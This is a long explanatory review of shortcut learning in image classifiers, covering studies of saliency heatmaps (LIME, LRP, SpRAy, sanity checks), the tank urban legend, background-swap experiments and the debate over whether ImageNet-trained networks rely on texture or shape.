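Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice that it is bad. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the output of Inception's early layers for these photographs. On 60 other photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and a husky otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

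They then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same images with LIME's explanations.

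| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These are large changes, but no comparison group looked at the ten images a second time without explanations. The two mistakes were also a strong hint, and almost half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The study is good evidence that heatmaps can help trained people notice a shortcut that is easy to see and name. It doesn't show how often classifiers learn such shortcuts from ordinary data, because the choice of photographs made this one almost certain.

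### A better test score for a worse model

The same team also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, in an experiment with text. They trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, using a public collection of posts from online discussion groups, and it was 94.0% accurate on an i.i.d. test. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

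The researchers removed many of these words by hand and trained a second classifier. They collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both classifiers on new data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by the test score would have chosen the worse classifier, which did little better than guessing on the web pages. Even the cleaned classifier reached only 69.0%, possibly because web pages differ from messages in other ways. But both classifiers were tested on the same pages, so those differences can't explain why the one with the higher test score did worse there.

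Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who were not experts in machine learning and showed them explanations from both classifiers for six messages. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. A cruder method, which deletes the most influential words until the answer changes, also helped people choose well, though less well than LIME. In a further experiment, recruits crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to the subject. Three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages.

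### Passing the score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the inside of the classifier as well as its answers. It starts with the score for a label and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, and so on down to the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

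*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ⱼ is the share, or "relevance", of neuron *j* in the upper layer and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron *i* contributed to it. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received three quarters of its input from one neuron and a quarter from another, those two get 4.5 and 1.5. Each step preserves the total, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the classifier's score:

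Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*).

A pixel with negative relevance counts against the label. Because the relevances sum to the score, the heatmap accounts for all of it, but may still attribute it to the wrong pixels. The rule has several versions, which treat negative contributions differently and produce different heatmaps.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The first was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older type that computes statistics about small patterns in the image and feeds them to a linear classifier. The second was a deep network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the PASCAL categories. The network's average precision was much higher overall (72.12% against 59.99%) but almost the same on horses (81.60% against 80.45%).

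In the heatmaps for horses, the network's highest relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was often in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag there, a copyright mark from a horse-picture website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

A heatmap only suggests what caused a decision, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to test it. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the tag must have caused the new label, and this conclusion holds even if LRP is unreliable.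 Across the test set, the Fisher-vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the network did about equally well on both.

The tag can't account for the whole score of 80.45%, because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of these came from riding competitions, where the classifier used the hurdles. It recognised boats by the water, and boats in front of the water had negative relevance because they covered some of it. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

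This shortcut really did reach a widely used benchmark by accident, but it doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such tags. The Fisher-vector classifier was trained only on PASCAL, which is small and not very varied. It also processed fixed regions of the image separately, which makes a mark that always sits in the same corner easy to learn. The network had already been trained on ImageNet's much more varied photographs, including categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the design from that of the extra data.

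### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

The deep network had an artefact of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it with a method they called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every image:

1. A program computes a heatmap for each photograph in a category and shrinks it to a grid of 20 by 20.
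2. It links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. It checks whether the linked heatmaps fall into separate clusters. For this it computes the eigenvalues of the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* records which heatmaps are linked and *D* how many links each one has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters. A few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump mean that the clusters have only a few links between them.
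4. A person looks at the clusters and decides whether each one makes sense.

For the Fisher-vector classifier and horses, this produced four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles, tags on upright photographs and tags on wide ones. For the deep network and aeroplanes, it produced an unexpected cluster in which the top and bottom edges of the image had high relevance. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually created plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

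Lapuschkin and colleagues again checked by changing the images. Filling the space with random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane" the most, and a plain sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders in a suitable colour raised the score. Borders at the top and bottom had a stronger effect than borders at the sides, which is consistent with aeroplane photographs being taken by pointing a camera at the sky. They concluded that the network used the borders but did not depend mainly on them.

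### The network that learned the weather

People were using a story about tanks to warn about shortcuts long before either study. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including those held back for testing, but fails on a new set. Then somebody notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

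The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces many versions of this story, which differ in almost every detail. The AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed it in 1992 as a "legend" in which the tanks were in the sunshine. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book the same year but left out the word "legend". Other versions are set in the 1980s or the Gulf War, or have the network learning the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. None of them can be traced to a report of the experiment. Jeff Kaufman, who also looked for a source in the blog post *Detecting Tanks*, thought it likely that somebody had made the story up, partly because nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to correct it.

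In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper about it in 1964. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither the paper nor Kanal's account mentions a failure, and an earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness.

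The other clue is a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The speaker described a network that could detect tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. The essay's author thinks that the talk was about Kanal's project and that people later repeated Fredkin's suggestion as fact. The link to Kanal is a guess, but no known study supports the usual version of the story.

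Accounts of the husky study are changing in a similar way. The essay quotes a 2017 article that presents the study as a case of a network that learned incorrectly, without mentioning that the researchers had intended this. Specialists simplify it too. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites the study as showing "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background", although the classifier that relied on snow was a logistic regression trained on 20 hand-picked images.

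The essay's author also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because modern training usually varies the brightness of the images and a researcher would become suspicious if a heatmap marked nothing on the tank. The second argument assumes that heatmaps are reliable.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing whether or not the network used the outline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output, and computed new heatmaps at each stage. This gradually destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains what it learned should change a great deal.

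Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, did not change even when the researchers randomised all the weights. Plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score, did change. So did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values.

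In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet several methods produced heatmaps that highlighted the shape of a handwritten digit. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without a network, and its output looked much like some of the heatmaps.

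At least one common form of LRP has the same weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows LRP heatmaps in which the structure of a bird remains visible after several rounds of randomisation. It also presents a modified method that removes much of that structure. The case against the horse tag would be much weaker if it rested on heatmaps alone.

Developers of new methods now run the randomisation test themselves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the heatmaps of its new image classifier change greatly when the weights are randomised. Passing the test shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but it could still mark the wrong part of the image.

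### Shortcuts that nobody knows to look for

In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to use known shortcuts. They took X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single category. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same cue to images it had placed in other categories. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the chosen category. In the normal network they used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

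They measured how closely each heatmap of an image with a tag resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical. In each cell below, the first figure is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for a network that did not.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
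| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first figures show that heatmaps can pick out a visible tag. But the second figures are nearly as high, and for the dogs the two hardly differ. Someone who saw the tag marked on a heatmap would therefore often suspect a network of using it when the network was ignoring it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods found it reliably even when the researchers knew about it. A network that relied on the brightness of the sky, as in the tank story, might go undetected for the same reason.

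Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. For a classifier with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its answers and 3 among those who also saw explanations but were not warned about possible shortcuts. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, the only explanation method that brought the median down to 2 was TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

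They concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are not effective for finding an unknown one. Part of this conclusion depends on how they simulated the unknown case, which was to compare heatmaps for images without the cue, where there was no tag to mark. In practice, test images from the same source will often contain the shortcut, as they did in PASCAL. Lapuschkin and colleagues found both the tag and the padding there without knowing about them beforehand. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed the conclusion. It proposed a different way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and argued that some may be effective.

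Newer work supports the worry about false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness, and concludes that explanations highlight what stands out in an image rather than what is informative for the task. A heatmap would therefore tend to highlight a watermark whether or not the classifier used it.

Other researchers have tried to learn more from heatmaps by combining many of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still includes SpRAy among the current methods. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages each heatmap's values within each segment of the image and collects the results in a table. In tests on data with known shortcuts, this revealed some that appeared in a small fraction of the images and changed position between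 them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticizes SpRAy and most other analyses for including no statistical test. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for several models, and calculates whether the rankings differ more than they would by chance.

Some research also tries to connect a shortcut with its source or its effects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the training images that led a network to a wrong prediction. In one experiment, a network had learned to associate a patch with dogs, and the patch made it mistake ships for dogs. The researchers measured how much of the method's attribution map fell on the patch. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps the regions that seem to contribute to a shortcut in a trained network, then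 intervenes on those regions inside the network to see whether its performance changes.

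## Edited images that separate shape, texture and background

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the horse tag mattered by cutting it out of some photographs and pasting it into another. Other researchers have edited thousands of images to learn how much classifiers depend on the background, and whether they recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or brickwork. The best-known finding is that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape, though later experiments have narrowed that claim considerably.

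### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as dogs, fish and musical instruments, and separated each object from its background. In some versions they blacked out the object or covered it with more background, and in others they kept only the object. They also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, either from the same group or from a group chosen at random.

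Networks could name the group from the background alone more often than guessing would allow. The pasted pictures show whether the background still matters when the object is visible. The networks did worse with a fish on a random background than with a fish on another fish's background. Cutting and pasting leaves hard edges and mismatched lighting, which might confuse a classifier, but all the pasted pictures have these flaws, so the networks must have been using the background.

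Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. With these backgrounds, a network misclassified up to 87.5% of the pictures, even though it classified the objects correctly on their own. This figure describes only the worst case. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, so progress on the benchmark had weakened this shortcut but not removed it.

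The review article *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* lists background changes among the edits that often fool networks but hardly affect people. Editing a background out of a picture is easier than removing its influence inside a trained network. Wang and Lu (2026) found in *Inference Dynamics* that a cue's influence spreads through the network, so in later layers, correcting the values at the cue's original location no longer cancels its effect.

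Even a classifier that ignored backgrounds might not follow the intended rule. It could recognise an elephant by a patch of grey, wrinkled skin.

### Mixing one object's shape with another's texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether shape or texture matters more when a convolutional network (CNN) classifies an image. For years, the usual account was that a CNN's early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into an object such as a car. This account did not explain why networks could still classify pictures after researchers had destroyed the overall layout, or why they had trouble with sketches, which have outlines but no texture.

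They began with simple edits. Four networks trained on ImageNet recognised nearly all of a set of ordinary photographs, in colour or in grey, and so did human volunteers. On black silhouettes the networks did much worse than people, and on line drawings the gap was larger still. But the networks had trained only on photographs, and a silhouette differs from a photograph in many ways besides its missing texture. The researchers therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs and gave contradictory evidence about the category. They made them as follows:

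1. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and aeroplane.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured things they used pictures crowded with the object, such as a wall of clocks.
3. They replaced any picture that one of the four networks got wrong, so that a later mistake could not come from an object or texture the network did not know.
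4. They combined the shape of one picture with the texture of another. Each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category produced five images, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the shape and the texture came from the same category, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The combining method, called style transfer, itself uses a trained network. Let *F*ᵢ(*p*) be the response of filter *i* at position *p* in one layer. The method summarises a texture by multiplying the responses of each pair of filters and adding up the products over the whole image:

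*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢ(*p*) *F*ⱼ(*p*).

Because the sum runs over all positions, *G* records which patterns occur together but not where they are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its *G* resembles that of the texture picture and the network's responses to it in a deeper layer resemble, at each position, those to the object picture. The result might be a cat with elephant skin. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) also describes a bear made of aluminium cans and the outline of an aeroplane filled with overlapping clock faces.

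Ten people saw each mixed image for a fifth of a second. A burst of visual noise followed, to limit any further processing, and they then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. The researchers gave the same images to the networks and calculated the shape bias:

shape bias = answers matching the shape ÷ (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture).

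| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three predictions was a cat. Deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results, as did one trained on a different dataset, Open Images.

Shape bias compares shape answers with texture answers and leaves out those that match neither, so it doesn't show how well a classifier uses either cue. A classifier that gives 300 shape answers and 700 texture answers has a shape bias of 30%, and so does one that gives 30 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 900 that match neither. The omission matters because Geirhos and colleagues found that many of the mixed images were hard for both people and networks.

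In a control experiment, the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. These people still showed a substantial shape bias, although they had little time to overrule a first impression.

### Networks that see only small patches

A network could go by texture only if texture were enough to tell ImageNet's categories apart. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, tested this with networks they called BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 that they changed so that no part of it can combine information from pixels far apart. It scores each small patch of the image separately for every category and averages the results:

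*S*(*c*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *s*(*c*, patch *n*),

where *s*(*c*, patch *n*) is the evidence for category *c* in one patch and *N* is the number of patches. The average does not depend on where the patches are. A BagNet can detect an eye and a patch of fur, but it has no way of checking that the eye is in the right place on the head.

The largest patches were 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, so each covered about 2% of the image. With these, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In the 2012 competition, the AlexNet entry trained only on the organisers' images had reached 83.6%, on a slightly different test set. A BagNet with patches only 9 pixels wide still reached 70.0%.

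BagNets show that a classifier can get most of the benchmark right from small patches, without putting the parts of an object together. This result doesn't establish whether an ordinary ResNet-50, which can see the whole image, also relies on small patches. But it does explain why training might never push a network to use overall shape, since the loss is already low once patches give the right answer.

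### Retraining on painted photographs

To stop networks from relying on texture, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This replaced the original textures but left the large shapes mostly recognisable. They used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used for the mixed test images, so that a network couldn't score well on those images just by learning the quirks of one method.

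The BagNets were a check on whether the repainting had worked. The figures are top-5 accuracies for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

| Network | Patch width in pixels | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | no limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The smaller the part of the image a network can process at once, the more accuracy it loses on the painted version. A network therefore has to combine information over longer distances in the image to do well on that version.

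An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got only 16.4% on the painted images. Training the same architecture on the painted images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. This is the clearest evidence that the original network's low shape bias was not built into its design. The retrained network also had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. But they had started the retraining from a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of that accuracy may have come from the earlier training.

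They then combined the two datasets and compared the results on three tests. In the table, the detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and outlines objects in PASCAL photographs. The corruption error, where lower is better, covers 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
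| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The last network beat the original on all three tests. Its lead on ImageNet was only 0.59 percentage points, and it had trained for much longer, but its improvements in detection and corruption error were larger. The training data contained no images damaged in these ways. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the network's robustness to its reliance on shape, which stays fairly stable when rain or noise spoils the texture.

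The table gives a reason to doubt that explanation. The network trained only on painted images had the 81% shape bias, yet its corruption error was slightly worse than the original's. It coped better with noise, snow and low contrast but much worse with blur and changes in brightness. Robustness improved against nearly every kind of damage only when the researchers mixed painted and ordinary images, which might help simply because the training data become more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* that stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises.

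Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks which rely on texture may be taking a shortcut. Texture is an unusual example of a shortcut because it is part of the object, as skin is part of an elephant, and it agrees with shape in nearly every natural photograph. Classifying by texture fails mainly on edited images and on photographs where bad weather or a bad camera has hidden the texture. As with non-robust features, calling texture a shortcut assumes that networks are meant to classify images the way people do.

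### Three objections to the mixed images

The claim that CNNs are biased towards texture became widely accepted, and mixed images became the standard test for it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was flawed in three ways.

They objected that the style-transfer method carried over colours and small shapes along with texture. A "clock texture" is an image filled with clocks, so a network that answers "clock" may be recognising the clocks by their shape. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that a texture can contain small-scale shapes. The objection is hard to answer for categories such as bottle, clock and keyboard. It is weaker for elephant skin, although wrinkles are also small contours.

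Burgert and colleagues also pointed out that the texture covered the entire image, including what had been a white background. A CNN adds up evidence over all positions, so the texture had more area in which to influence the answer than the shape did. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still mostly went by shape, and the networks' texture bias became less pronounced, as the objection predicts. A filled silhouette also lacks the contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of the background. Even so, it suggests that the original figures for the networks' texture bias are too high.

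The third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have prompted them to look for shapes. The volunteers who had to go by texture used the same icons, so their difficulty doesn't rule this out. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment but did not show mixed images, so they did not measure the icons' effect. That effect would have to be very large to explain the difference between 95.9% and 22.1%.

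### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues had a more general complaint, which is that a forced choice between two cues measures preference, whereas the important question is what a classifier depends on. They proposed to weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a grid of 3 by 3 tiles and shuffled the tiles.
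- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a grid of 6 by 6, which breaks up smaller parts such as a head or a wheel.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to grey.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

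| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
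| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues found that a basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they removed much of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes. They concluded that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape.

The results are hard to compare because the alterations were not equally strong. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet photographs, bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape. Removing about half the texture lowered accuracy less than removing about four fifths of the shape, but even a classifier that used both cues equally would be expected to show this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce cues rather than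 remove them, and that no method can isolate one perfectly.

Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp edges where the tiles meet. As a control, the researchers drew similar lines on photographs without moving any tiles. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, and actual shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines therefore don't explain the whole loss, as Burgert and colleagues say, but they can explain a large part of it for this network. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with shuffled tiles, so its loss from shuffling is much better evidence about shape.

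The scoring rule also affected the results. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When the researchers instead took the highest-scoring category as the network's answer, the basic ResNet-50's result with local shape disrupted rose from 28% to 36%. The result for ConvNeXtV2, the best CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, close to people's. The networks' ranking didn't change.

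A classifier may not need much texture to tell 16 broad categories apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many dog breeds, the basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy per category after texture suppression and 24% after local shape disruption. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the categories. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and stone walls.

### What is left of the texture claim

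The two experiments test different things, so their results conflict less than they may seem to. Mixed images test which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture disagree, while suppressing texture tests whether the remaining cues are enough. A classifier that used texture whenever it could and shape otherwise would have a shape bias of 0% on mixed images but keep all its accuracy on photographs without texture. The basic ResNet-50's result of 80% with texture suppressed shows that it can manage with less texture, but it doesn't show that the model ignores texture in ordinary photographs.

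The same point applies to people. They kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the researchers cut each image into nine tiles and shuffled them, but few psychologists would conclude that people don't use overall shape. The participants could evidently recognise a dog from its head even when the rest of the picture made no sense.

The dispute is also partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted "local textures" with "global object shapes", which leaves no clear place for a feature such as an eye or a paw. Burgert and colleagues call these features local shape. Neither experiment can distinguish reliance on an eye from reliance on a patch of fur that contains an eye. A tile in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches that a BagNet uses would lie entirely within one tile. Shuffling would therefore disrupt nearly all of these patches, even though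 a BagNet cannot use overall shape. A large loss of accuracy after shuffling is consistent with reliance on small patches, which is close to what Geirhos and colleagues proposed.

The original experiment still stands as a finding about behaviour. On those mixed images, CNNs trained in the usual way gave far more texture answers than people did. The BagNet result also stands, since it didn't use mixed images. The broader idea that a CNN trained on ImageNet is by nature a texture recogniser that makes little use of shape has not held up. Burgert and colleagues' evidence against it is good, although their experiment doesn't establish that shape matters more than texture.

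They also found that the features a network relies on most depend on the kind of picture. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed than those trained on everyday photographs, presumably because a field or a housing estate has no standard outline. On several collections of medical images, removing colour reduced accuracy the most. A low shape bias may therefore be sensible in a network that maps farmland, even if it might be a fault in one that names animals.

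### Training and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that data augmentation plays a large part in producing CNNs' bias towards texture. Augmentation means altering the training images at random to make them more varied. A standard form of it cuts out a random piece of each photograph and enlarges it. The piece may show the texture of an elephant's flank but not the animal's outline, and it is still labelled "elephant". When the researchers took less extreme crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, the resulting networks classified mixed images by shape more than half the time. These changes affected this bias more than the choice of architecture did.

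Burgert and colleagues' table includes two ResNet-50s with the same design. The one with modern training, which included stronger augmentation and lasted much longer, kept 62% of its accuracy after local shape disruption, while the other kept 28%. But EfficientNet kept only 24% and MobileNetV3 22%, although both also had modern training, so design or size probably matters as well as training.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, goes further and argues that the texture bias of CNNs comes from their architecture, that more data or augmentation won't remove it, and that networks need new designs that can relate distant parts of an image. The strongest version of this argument is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 whose shape bias rose to 81% after it trained on painted images. A more limited version could still be right. A network can classify mixed images by shape without correctly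 grasping how all the parts fit together, and CNNs may be poor at grasping this whatever they train on.

### Vision transformers and models that use language

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets all of them exchange information, so distance within the image matters less than in a CNN. Early studies found that transformers had a weaker texture bias than CNNs. But in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 trained with modern methods, which is evidence against the idea that transformers are inherently much more sensitive to shape.

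Scale and the type of training seem to make more difference. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a very large transformer trained on about four billion images. People score 96%, and many earlier networks scored 20% to 30%. In the suppression experiment, the model closest to people was CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million images with their captions. With local shape disrupted, CLIP kept 75.8% of its accuracy and people kept 76.3%. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct training towards what a picture is about, but CLIP also trained on far more images than most of the other models, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more images.

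Vision-language models answer written questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested such models on mixed images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* and found that they often had a higher shape bias than the image networks inside them. Asking about texture often moved the answers towards texture, while asking about shape had a limited effect. Because these models' shape bias depends partly on how the question is worded, a single figure for a model can mislead.

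### Testing shape without a competing texture

A model with a high shape bias favors shape over texture when the two conflict, but it may still perceive shape poorly. Newer experiments test shape perception directly. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images made from exactly the same patches, arranged to look like a different kind of object in each image. A classifier gets credit only if it names both objects. Small patches can't distinguish the two images because they are the same in both, and a BagNet, which classifies images from small patches, did no better than chance.

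Results varied widely across the 86 models. The best were transformers trained on either captioned or unlabeled images, such as SigLIP2 and DINOv2. So at least some current models use the arrangement of parts, which BagNets had shown to be largely unnecessary for ImageNet. The researchers argue against forcing a choice between shape and texture, since a good vision system should use both.

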